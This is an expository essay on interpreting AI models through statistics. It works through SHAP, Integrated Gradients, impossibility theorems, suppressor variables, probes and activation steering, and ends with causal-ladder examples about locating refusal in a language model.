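# What statistics computed from an AI model can tell us, and when they measure an intuitive concept

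## What a statistic of a model is

Interpretability is the study of how trained AI models produce their outputs. A large model contains billions of adjustable numbers, too many for anyone to read, so interpretability methods summarize it with far fewer. They might return an importance score for each input, the accuracy of a small predictor that reads the model's internal values, or a few directions in a high-dimensional space. People use these results to support claims in ordinary words, such as "this feature was important" or "the model believes that statement." Whether the results support such a claim depends on exactly what the method computed and how that quantity relates to a word like "important" or "believes."

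### Models as functions

A model is a function that takes an input, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns an output, such as a risk score. If the input is $d$ numbers and the output is one number, we write the function as $f:\mathbb{R}^d\to\mathbb{R}$. Developers choose a flexible family of functions and run a training procedure that adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the model is one fixed function from that family.

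A neural network offers more to look at than inputs and outputs, because it computes its output in stages. The intermediate numbers are its activations. In a language model, each token (a word or a piece of one) starts as a long vector and passes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as a sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

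$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + h^{l}_{\text{attn}} + h^{l}_{\text{ffn}}$$

Here $x^l$ is the running vector at layer $l$, the attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward term transforms each token's vector separately. A researcher can record $x^l$ for any input, or overwrite it and let the rest of the computation run on the altered value.

### Statistics of distributions, datasets and functions

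A statistic is usually a number that summarises something bigger. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) extend the word to models, starting from two familiar cases.

A *statistic of a probability distribution* is any rule $F:\mathcal{P}(\mathbb{R}^d)\to\mathbb{R}^k$ that takes a distribution and returns $k$ numbers. For example, the mean of a fair die is 3.5. A *statistic of a dataset* is a rule $F:\mathbb{R}^{d\times m}\to\mathbb{R}^k$ that takes $m$ data points instead. If three rolls of the die give 2, 6 and 4, their average is 4. People also call this average "the mean", although it describes the three rolls rather than the die.

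The p-value is also a statistic of a dataset. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, give the American Statistical Association's definition: the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would equal its observed value or be more extreme. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses. Let the model be a fair coin with independent tosses, and let the summary be the distance between the number of heads and five. Zero, one, nine or ten heads are at least as extreme as the result, and they account for 22 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences. So $p\approx 0.021$. (This is not the probability that the coin is fair.)

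Now the new definition. A *statistic of a function* is a rule

$$(f,\mathcal{D},x)\;\longmapsto\;F(f,\mathcal{D},x)=(F_1,\dots,F_k)$$

that takes a function $f$, a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and one input $x$, and returns $k$ numbers. A given statistic may ignore some of these arguments. The derivative of $f$ at $x$ makes no use of $\mathcal{D}$. The generalisation error, which is the average loss of $f$ on fresh examples, makes no use of a particular $x$. (It does need correct answers to compare with, so $\mathcal{D}$ has to cover labels as well as inputs.) SHAP, a popular method for scoring input features, uses all three arguments. Measures of fairness and of robustness to tampering fit the definition too, although few people would call them explanations.

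The definition concerns exact quantities, but researchers mostly have estimates. If a classifier gets 37 of 1,000 held-out examples wrong, its test error of 3.7% is an estimate of its generalisation error, which nobody can observe directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) mainly argues that interpretability findings are also inferences from limited data and need stated uncertainty like any other estimate. It adds that the quantities worth estimating are often causal, such as what the network would do if someone changed it.

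### Two statistics of a two-feature function

Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1(1+x_2)$ and the input $x=(4,2)$, where the output is 12. Which feature mattered more?

One candidate answer is the derivative, which is $1+x_2=3$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_1=4$ with respect to $x_2$. The second feature ranks higher by this statistic.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and it borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in the set $S$ keep their actual values and the others vary. The score of feature $i$ is

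$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

which is the average change in $v$ from fixing feature $i$, over every order in which one could fix the features. With two features there are two orders, each with weight one half.

Averages need a distribution. Let $x_1$ be 0 or 4 and $x_2$ be 0 or 2, with equal chances and independently of each other. The four possible outputs are 0, 0, 4 and 12, so with nothing fixed the average is 4. Fixing $x_1=4$ raises it to 8. Fixing only $x_2=2$ gives 6, and fixing both gives 12. Then

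$$\phi_1=\tfrac12[(8-4)+(12-6)]=5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12[(6-4)+(12-8)]=3.$$

The scores add up to 8, the gap between this output and the average output. And the first feature is now ahead.

The scores also change when the data change but the function stays the same. Suppose the two features always go together, so that the data contain only $(0,0)$ and $(4,2)$, equally often. The average output is now 6, and the scores depend on what "the others vary" means. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes the two common choices. The *observational* version averages over the values the other features take in data that match the fixed ones. Each feature then determines the other, so fixing either one gives 12, and the scores are 3 and 3. The *interventional* version draws the other features from their overall distribution,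 whatever the fixed values are. Fixing $x_1$ then gives 8, fixing $x_2$ gives 6, and the scores are 4 and 2. Computing these scores requires evaluating $f$ at $(4,0)$ and $(0,2)$, which never occur in the data.

| Statistic at $x=(4,2)$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 3 | 4 |
| SHAP, independent features | 5 | 3 |
| SHAP, linked features, observational | 3 | 3 |
| SHAP, linked features, interventional | 4 | 2 |

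The last two rows are both called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the observational average, then assume independent features as one way to simplify the computation.

### The main methods

SHAP and the derivative are *feature attribution* methods, which give each input feature a score meant to express how much it mattered to a prediction. The features might be columns of a table, pixels or words. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods all approximate the model's output as a baseline plus one score per feature. LIME, the best known of the six, fits a small linear model to the outputs of $f$ near the input and reports its coefficients.

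The remaining methods work on activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a *probe* as a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal representations. They label a set of sentences (as true or false, say), run them through the network, record the activations at some layer, and fit a simple predictor from activations to labels. The usual statistic is the probe's accuracy on new sentences. High accuracy means that the activations correlate with the property, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) identifies this limitation as one of the two main difficulties with probing, along with finding data that precisely specify the concept.

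If the probe is linear, its weights form a vector in the space of activations, called a *direction*. The proposal is that a concept grows stronger as activations move along its direction. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of reported directions, including ones for refusal, sentiment, truth and political beliefs. It is unsettled how widely this holds. Sharkey and colleagues judge that the success of linear probes supports the claim that *some* concepts correspond to directions, but they cite work showing that in some models not *all* concepts do.

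A probe can find only a concept that somebody thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum

$$x\approx\sum_j a_j f_j$$

where the $f_j$ are directions from a large learned dictionary and nearly all of the $a_j$ are zero. Its training favours accurate reconstruction and penalises using many dictionary items at once. The motivation is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks pack in more concepts than they have dimensions. The hope is that each dictionary item stands for one concept. The rewriting loses information, sometimes a lot of it: Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million items, and the model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the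 computation.

*Steering* and *ablation* change the activations instead of reading them. To steer, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction $v$, replacing $x$ with $x+\alpha v$. To ablate, the researcher removes part of the activations, for instance by setting a component's output to zero or by subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along $v$. In both cases, the statistic compares the model's behaviour with and without the change.

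These internal methods don't quite fit the definition. A probe may score differently on two networks that compute the same function by different steps, so its accuracy can't be a statistic of the function alone. Bordt and colleagues say in a footnote that methods that depend on how a network implements its function require the space of network parameters instead of the space of functions. This fix seems right, and nothing else in the account depends on which space is used.

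They also point out that people use the two groups of methods differently. An attribution method applies one fixed rule to every model. Researchers who study activations usually hold one model fixed and search for a rule that reveals something about it, and anyone who tries enough rules will eventually find one that looks meaningful.

### Where the view came from

The statistical view grew out of dissatisfaction with the words "explanation" and "interpretable", which researchers had applied to hundreds of methods without agreeing on what either meant. Klein, El-Assady and Jäger (2022), in *From Correlation to Causation*, compared the field's practice with the statistician's routine of sampling, modelling and testing, and wondered whether researchers had "been doing classical statistics all along". The preprint *Statistics without Interpretation* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2024) defines an explanation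 as a statistic of a function together with a claim that the statistic is useful for interpretation, so anyone who calls a statistic an explanation needs evidence that it is useful in this way.

Eric Raidl joined as a third author when the argument became a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In *Position*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025) urge the field to recognise its parallels with applied statistics. They drop the formal definition of "explanation" and instead ask which specific questions a given statistic can answer. They also draw on philosophers' work about turning everyday notions into formal ones. The main opponents of their position are researchers who want a machine's explanations to resemble the reasons people give for their own actions.

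### Form and interpretation

Anyone who accepts the definitions in the worked example has to accept the numbers, but can still disagree about which feature mattered more. Bordt and colleagues therefore separate the mathematical form of a statistic from its interpretation. They use *intuitive concept* to mean an everyday notion, such as importance, trust or belief, that exists before any formal definition of it. A statistic has an *interpretation* if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relation between the two is clear. So a statistic can lack an interpretation because it formalises no intuitive concept, or because there is a concept but nobody can say how the formula relates to it.

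Some statistics of a model answer questions that people ask without any mathematics. Test error answers "How often will this model be wrong on new cases?", provided the new cases resemble the test data. A *counterfactual explanation* is the nearest input that would have received a different result. It shows a rejected loan applicant what would have had to be different, though the same answer may not apply to the next applicant. The relation between these statistics and the questions they answer is clear largely because the limits of both are well understood.

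A statistic can have a simple formula and still lack a clear interpretation. The gradient (the list of all the derivatives) takes one line to define, yet Bordt and von Luxburg find it unclear whether the gradient of an image classifier can be used to answer any question a person would ask. They recommend assuming that a statistic has no interpretation until someone demonstrates one, since infinitely many rules turn functions into numbers and most of them are meaningless. The demonstration can be empirical. Doctors rely on biomarkers whose workings they only partly understand, because careful studies have established what a high reading predicts. Similar studies could establish how to interpret a statistic of a model.

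Attribution scores are the hard case because they are meant to measure importance, but different methods give very different scores for the same prediction. Bordt and colleagues rightly conclude that the methods can't all be formalising the same concept. One of the methods may still have importance right, or "important" may cover several notions that different scores capture. The toy function suggests the second possibility. The derivative of 4 means that a tiny increase in $x_2$ raises the output by about four times as much. The SHAP score of 5 means that when the 8-unit gap between this output and the average is divided by Shapley's rule, $x_1$ receives 5 units. Each score correctly answers a question someone could ask, and "Which feature was important?" could mean either question.

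## Questions that input-output statistics can and cannot answer

People seldom ask the questions that the derivative and the SHAP score answer. They want to know whether a higher income would have got the loan approved, or whether a model that reads X-rays responds to a watermark. We should check that a score can answer such a question before using it to do so.

### The shared-value test

A statistic answers a question about a model only if all the models that share its value also share the answer. Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of models under consideration, $T(f)$ the value of the statistic and $Q(f)$ the answer. Then $T$ answers $Q$ on $\mathcal F$ when

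$$T(f)=T(g)\;\Rightarrow\;Q(f)=Q(g)\qquad\text{for all } f,g\in\mathcal F.$$

A statistic fails this test if even one pair of models has the same value but different answers, because someone who knows only the value can't tell which of the two models they have.

Statisticians call this idea *identification*. *A general theory of identification* (2020) describes it as the study of what we can learn from data, which logically comes before how to learn it. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) states the condition above in nearly the same form, and adds that the competing models have to agree only on the quantity of interest.

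The result depends on $\mathcal F$. Suppose we know a model's gradient at one input. The gradient determines the effect of every change to that input if the model has to be linear, but only the effect of infinitesimal changes if the model could be any differentiable function.

A statistic can also narrow the possible answers without leaving only one. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) uses the term *identified set* for all answers compatible with the evidence and assumptions.

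SHAP's interventional scores depend on the averages $v(S)$, one for each subset $S$ of features. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that someone who knows the output and all $d$ scores has $d$ equations for $2^d-1$ unknown averages. With ten features, that is 10 equations for 1,023 unknowns, so the equations alone cannot determine the averages. Whether the scores are still informative depends on the class of functions.

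### Same score, opposite behaviour

An attribution method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the given input and on a baseline input. If there is only one feature, its score must equal the whole difference.

Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}3x & x\le 0.5\\ 2-x & x>0.5.\end{cases}$$

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But at the input, $f$ is rising and $g$ is falling, so we can't tell from the score whether raising the feature would raise the output.

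Integrated Gradients, a popular complete method, loses the information by averaging. It takes the average slope along the straight path from baseline to input and multiplies it by the distance travelled. For $g$, the slope is 3 on half the path and $-1$ on the other half, so the average is 1, although the user asked only about the end of the path.

Two more functions complete the picture:

| Up to 0.5 | After 0.5 | Score | Slope at the input |
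|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $3x$ | $2-x$ | 1 | −1 |
| $2x$ | $2-2x$ | 0 | −2 |
| $5x-2$ | $x$ | 3 | 1 |

The third function has a score of zero and the steepest slope at the input. The fourth is identical to $f$ near the input, but its score is three times that of $f$.

Extra knowledge about the model sometimes helps. Suppose we know that the slope always stays between -3 and 3. Then a score of 3 means the output climbed at the maximum rate the whole way, so it must have been rising as it reached the input. But a score of 1 still allows both $f$ and $g$.

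### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this happens at every input, for any sufficiently flexible class of models. They consider two practical tasks. In *algorithmic recourse*, the user wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better result. In *spurious feature identification*, the user wants to know whether the output responds to a feature that it should ignore. Both tasks concern what the model does when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its value at the input $x$.

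The theorem covers methods with two properties. Write $\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)$ for the score of feature $j$, where $\mu$ is a baseline distribution. *Completeness* now reads

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}f(X).$$

*Linearity* applies when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. It requires feature $j$ to get the same score as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP have both properties.

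Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is a set of models $\mathcal F_0$, such as those that follow a particular rising curve near $x$. The alternative $\mathcal F_1$ contains models that follow a particular falling curve. The user sees only the scores $\phi$ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\phi)$. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the least favourable model:

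$$\text{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big],\qquad \text{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\Phi(f,\mu,x)).$$

A perfect test has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 1. A user who ignores the scores and always rejects gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and one who flips a coin gets 0.5 on each. The two numbers add up to 1 for any way of guessing that ignores the scores.

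The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. Feature $j$ can take values further than $\delta$ from $x_j$, and the baseline distribution gives some of those values positive probability. If the baseline is the training data, one training example out there is enough.
2. The class contains models that follow the chosen curves near $x$ and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

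Under these assumptions, every complete and linear method and every test $h$ satisfy

$$\text{Spec}+\text{Sens}\le 1.$$

So no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The proof builds models to order. Choose any curve $c$ for the model to follow near $x$, and any number $\phi$. Let the output depend on feature $j$ alone, so that the other features score 0. Completeness then forces the score of feature $j$ to be

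$$c(x_j)-\mathbb E[f_j(X_j)].$$

The curve determines the first term. But the average includes baseline points away from $x$, where we can choose the function freely, and tilting it there moves the average to whatever value makes the score equal $\phi$. (This recipe produces the function $g$ above. To give the curve $2-x$ a score of $\phi$, draw a line of slope $1+2\phi$ below 0.5. With $\phi=1$ the line is $3x$.)

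We can build one model that rises near $x$ and another that falls, both with all scores equal to 0. A test that uses only these scores rejects with the same probability $h(0)$ for both models, so its specificity is at most $1-h(0)$ and its sensitivity is at most $h(0)$.

For any input, we can find models that have all the same scores but differ in exactly the behaviour the user asked about. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival, but a score of zero doesn't support that conclusion by itself.

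### Where the theorem does not apply

The impossibility result doesn't apply to linear models. If $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, any complete and linear method gives feature $j$ the score $w_j(x_j-\mathbb E X_j)$. Someone who knows the input and the baseline average can recover $w_j$ by division, unless $x_j$ equals the average. The result doesn't apply to the gradient either, because the gradient isn't complete. It describes the model correctly in a small enough neighbourhood of the input, but not necessarily beyond it. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for observational SHAP but don't prove one.

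Bounding the model's slope doesn't help in general, since the proof still works. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also gives an example of a regression model whose output changes at a bounded rate but whose SHAP scores are misleading. Another option is to give up one of the two properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity and rejects completeness as overly restrictive.

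The most serious objection is that the theorem is about the worst case, and training may rarely produce the awkward functions in the proof. If most trained models with a positive score were rising at the input, a positive score would still be good evidence that a model is rising there, even though the score fails the shared-value test.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies. One is a calculation for very simple models of the form $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For $n=2$, the input $x=1$, and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square $\tfrac12$, the score is $\tfrac a2-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. They have opposite signs when $a$ is between $\tfrac12$ and 2, which happens in about 29% of draws. Their general result is that the error rate is between a quarter and a half for a range of baselines.

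The other reply is experimental and uses five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria, and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, and CIFAR-10 photographs). Ten networks were trained on each dataset from different random seeds. Average test accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 80% on credit approval and CIFAR-10 to 100% on wine.

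To get the true answers, they took 20 test examples per network and moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction. For recourse, they checked whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparable cases. They then tried to predict these answers from the attribution scores, using 40 cutoffs, and plotted true positives against false positives.

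SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient and two other local methods, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), sometimes did much better. On image data, every method was close to guessing.

The table results are stronger evidence against SHAP and Integrated Gradients than the image results, because other methods succeeded on the same table tasks. The image results are not specific to complete methods, and they may partly reflect a mismatch, since the software approximated SHAP by blocking out groups of pixels while the tasks were about single pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues published curves without a summary number for each, so "close to guessing" is a judgment by eye. Even so, the experiments make it hard to argue that ordinary training avoids the problem.

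### Querying the model

Recourse is a question about $f$ near $x$, and anyone who can run the model can evaluate $f$ near $x$.

Suppose a model's output never changes by more than a given feature does, and we want to know whether raising that feature by up to 0.05 can ever move the output by 0.01 or more. We can run the model with the feature raised by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the output moves by at least 0.01 anywhere in this range, then at the nearest of the five points it differs from its original value by at least 0.005. The five runs will therefore always detect the effect, and if the model ignores the feature, its output won't change in any of them.

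The number of evaluations needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 random evaluations would catch a change of this size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This assumes that the region where the output responds lies well inside the tested range. If the region sits in a corner, only half its width falls inside the range in each of the ten dimensions, and the search could take about a thousand times as many evaluations. SHAP also needs many evaluations. To compute it for the tables, Bilodeau and colleagues combined 100 background examples with 500 samples of feature subsets, which takes about 50,000 evaluations for one explanation.

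Repeated queries do better than SHAP because they use the model evaluations to answer the question directly. SHAP evaluates the model at many points far from the input and then averages the results.

People outside the company that owns a model may not have enough access for this. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors who can query a model for predictions with their explanations and want to check that the two are consistent. In the worst case, they may need a very large number of queries when the data is high-dimensional, so a dishonest provider could make up explanations with little risk of being caught. In *XAudit* (2022), the number of queries an audit needs depends on the class of models and the type of explanation, and explanations reduced that number significantly in average-case experiments.

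### Questions about the world

Doctors and scientists often care less about the model than about what it predicts. If a model diagnoses a disease and an attribution method marks a feature as important, they tend to conclude that the feature is related to the disease.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a very small example where this is wrong. Let $Y$ be the target, let $X_2$ be independent of $Y$, and let

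$$X_1=Y-X_2.$$

The best model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$, which recovers $Y$ exactly. It gives $X_2$ a weight of 1, although $X_2$ carries no information about $Y$.

To see why the model needs $X_2$, suppose $X_1 = Y + X_2$, where $Y$ and $X_2$ are independent and each is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Half the time, $X_1$ is $2$ or $-2$, which determines $Y$. The rest of the time, $X_1$ is $0$, and $Y$ is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$. A model can therefore predict $Y$ correctly 75% of the time from $X_1$ alone, but only 50% of the time from $X_2$ alone. With both features it can be right 100% of the time, because subtracting $X_2$ from $X_1$ gives $Y$.

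A *suppressor variable*, such as $X_2$, has no association with the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Suppressors differ from *confounders*, which influence both a feature and the target. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a model that relies on an unstable confounder may fail on new data, whereas suppressors often improve performance.

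Here is what several statistics make of the example. Where the score depends on the input, the input is $X_1=0$, $X_2=1$.

| Statistic | $X_1$ | $X_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP, interventional | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP, observational | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Increase in mean squared error after shuffling the feature | 4 | 2 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Interventional SHAP gives all the credit to the feature that is unrelated to the target. Only the covariance gives it none.

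Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to have the *statistical association property*: if the method marks feature $X_j$ as important, then $X_j$ and $Y$ are statistically dependent. It's a minimum requirement, since a method could satisfy it and still go wrong in other ways. The methods they list as lacking it include:

- gradients, LIME and Integrated Gradients
- Shapley values, including both versions of SHAP
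- permutation importance (the shuffling in the table)
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies
- layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass scores backwards through a network
- counterfactual explanations
- pixel flipping, which removes features and measures how much worse the model gets

Researchers often use pixel flipping to check whether other methods' explanations are correct. Removing a suppressor makes the model worse, so this check gives higher scores to methods that highlight suppressors.

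A suppressor can get a larger weight than the informative feature, so ignoring small scores doesn't solve the problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a noisier version of the example. If the noise in the two features has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the weight on the suppressor is $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight on the informative feature. With $c=0.8$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude.

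Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested the methods on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. The class signal occupied two patches on the left. A distractor, unrelated to the class, overlapped one of these patches and also covered a patch on the right, so any importance assigned to the right side was a mistake. Across 100 datasets, they measured how well each method's scores separated signal pixels from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off near 0.6, even when the classifier was almost perfect. Methods that use the covariance between features and output came close to 1. The researchers used linear data and added the distractor on purpose, so the study doesn't tell us how often such mistakes happen in practice.

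### The model or the data?

A defender of attribution methods can reply that the scores describe the model, not the data. The function $x_1+x_2$ does depend on $x_2$, so giving $x_2$ a score of zero would misdescribe the function. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use this distinction to compare the two versions of SHAP in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and argue that the right choice depends on the application.

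The reply is correct, but accepting it means the scores can't be used for most of what people want from them. In the example, the weight of 1 on $X_2$ means only that if someone types in a larger $X_2$ and leaves $X_1$ alone, the output rises by the same amount. If $X_2$ increases in the world, $X_1$ falls to match and the output stays the same. Knowing $X_2$ by itself also doesn't help predict $Y$.

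The shared-value test shows why the other two answers are missing. Imagine a second world in which $X_1$ has the same distribution as before but is independent of $X_2$, and $Y=X_1+X_2$. The best model is still the same function, and the gradient and interventional SHAP still give the same scores, even though $X_2$ is now related to the target. We therefore can't tell from these scores which world the model came from. The covariance can distinguish the two worlds because it uses the joint distribution of the features and because the output here equals $Y$. For an inaccurate model, it would show which features covary with the output, which may not be the ones that covary with the target.

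Haufe and colleagues are right that this matters for common uses of attribution. Suppose a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. We can't tell from the weight alone whether the model is using sex to predict performance or to remove the influence of sex from another feature, such as a test score.

The sign of a score can mislead as well. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. They assume that glucose is

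$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise. A large breakfast explains a high reading and so makes diabetes less likely *given that reading*. Observational Shapley values for $C$ come out negative, as though a big breakfast protected people from diabetes. We know better only because we know what causes what.

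A method with the statistical association property can miss features that matter only in combination. Let $Y$ be 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Each coin alone is independent of $Y$, but together they determine it, so the method can't mark either coin as important. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at one feature at a time misses such interactions. They propose a version of Shapley values that calculates what would happen if someone *set* the other features, instead of conditioning on their observed values. This version gives the breakfast a score of zero, but the user has to supply a causal diagram. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the suppressor problem without assuming a linear model.

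### Statistics with a clear scope

Bordt and colleagues name both counterfactual explanations and *anchors* as methods with a clear interpretation. Additive models, which people often call interpretable by design, are a useful comparison.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision, and which change is smallest depends on how we measure size. Suppose the decision in the suppressor example is positive when $x_1+x_2>0$, and the input is $(0,1)$. The smallest change by straight-line distance is to lower both features by 0.5, which gives $(-0.5,0.5)$. If we add up the absolute changes instead, lowering $x_1$ by 1, lowering $x_2$ by 1, and splitting that decrease between them are all equally small.

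A counterfactual doesn't show whether the change would improve the actual outcome that the model predicts. Reaching the nearest boundary point requires changing $X_2$, which has no effect on $Y$. Similarly, a bank's model might approve an applicant who closes a credit card, even though closing it doesn't make the applicant any more likely to repay.

An anchor is a short list of conditions that nearly guarantees the same prediction for similar inputs. We can use it to answer which of an input's features are enough to keep its prediction the same. In the suppressor example with input $(2,-1)$, the condition $X_1=2$ is enough, since the sum is positive whichever value $X_2$ takes. For $(0,1)$, the anchor has to include both features.

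An anchor does not determine the prediction when its conditions are not met, so if $X_1$ is not 2, the prediction may or may not change. We also cannot use an anchor to determine whether its features are related to the target. The anchor for $(0,1)$ contains a suppressor, and in the experiment with artificial images, anchors also marked pixels unrelated to the class.

An additive model has the form

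$$f(x)=b+\sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

where each $f_i$ is a curve that depends on one feature. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes the value of each curve as that feature's contribution to the output. The curves answer "How would the prediction change if this feature went from $a$ to $b$ and the others stayed the same?" The answer is $f_i(b)-f_i(a)$, and it's the same for every input. Here the user needs the whole curve. The models in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof are themselves additive, so one score per feature can hide the slope even for a model this simple.

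We can't tell from the curves which features are related to the target. The suppressor model $x_1+x_2$ is additive, and its two curves are identical straight lines. Ranking features one at a time can also miss important information. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) points out that several correlated features may each look unimportant even when their joint signal is crucial.

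Additive models also leave out interactions. Suppose the truth is $x_1x_2$, with both features 0 or 1. Adding either feature alone to an empty input changes nothing, and adding both changes the output by 1. If we give the features fixed contributions $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the errors for the three cases add up to

$$|\alpha_1|+|\alpha_2|+|1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2|\ge 1,$$

whatever contributions we choose. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, prove lower bounds of this kind for larger products, and find numerically that the bounds grow exponentially with the number of features. Giving contributions to suitable *groups* of features can reduce the error to zero.

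Some additive models include extra terms for pairs of features, which makes them more accurate but harder to read. We can write $x_1x_2$ as a pure interaction in which neither feature has an effect of its own. We can also write the same function as

$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac14+(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12),$$

in which each feature has an effect of one half. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) shows that reading such terms naively can lead to contradictory conclusions on real datasets. Its remedy is a convention that selects one way of splitting the function. If the four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally common, the convention selects the version with effects of one half, because its interaction term averages to zero over either feature.

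## Questions that statistics of activations can and cannot answer

By recording and overwriting activations, researchers can tell apart two networks that always give the same output but compute it differently. People usually study a network's internals to answer more ambitious questions, such as which part of a language model's computation determines whether it refuses a request, and full access to the activations may not be enough to answer them.

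### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such questions using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung isn't enough for a claim on a higher rung.

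For example, let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses a prompt and 0 if it complies, and let $h$ be the activations at some layer.

*Association.* A researcher trains a probe to predict whether a model refuses a prompt, $y$, from the activations at one layer, $h$. If the probe succeeds, then $p(y\mid h)\neq p(y)$, and refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. If every refused prompt in the data mentions a weapon and no other prompt does, a probe that detects weapon words will predict refusal perfectly, even if the layer plays no part in the decision.

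In an intervention, the researcher replaces a layer's activation $h$ with another value $\tilde h$, runs the rest of the network, and compares $p(y\mid do(h:=\tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. If refusals become more common, changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts. The layer may still not be *the* refusal mechanism, and the edit may fail against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training).

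A *counterfactual* question is whether, for one prompt $x_0$ on which a jailbreak worked, some edit would have made the model refuse, so that $y_{h\leftarrow\tilde h}(x_0)=1$. An edit that works on $x_0$ may have no effect on other prompts.

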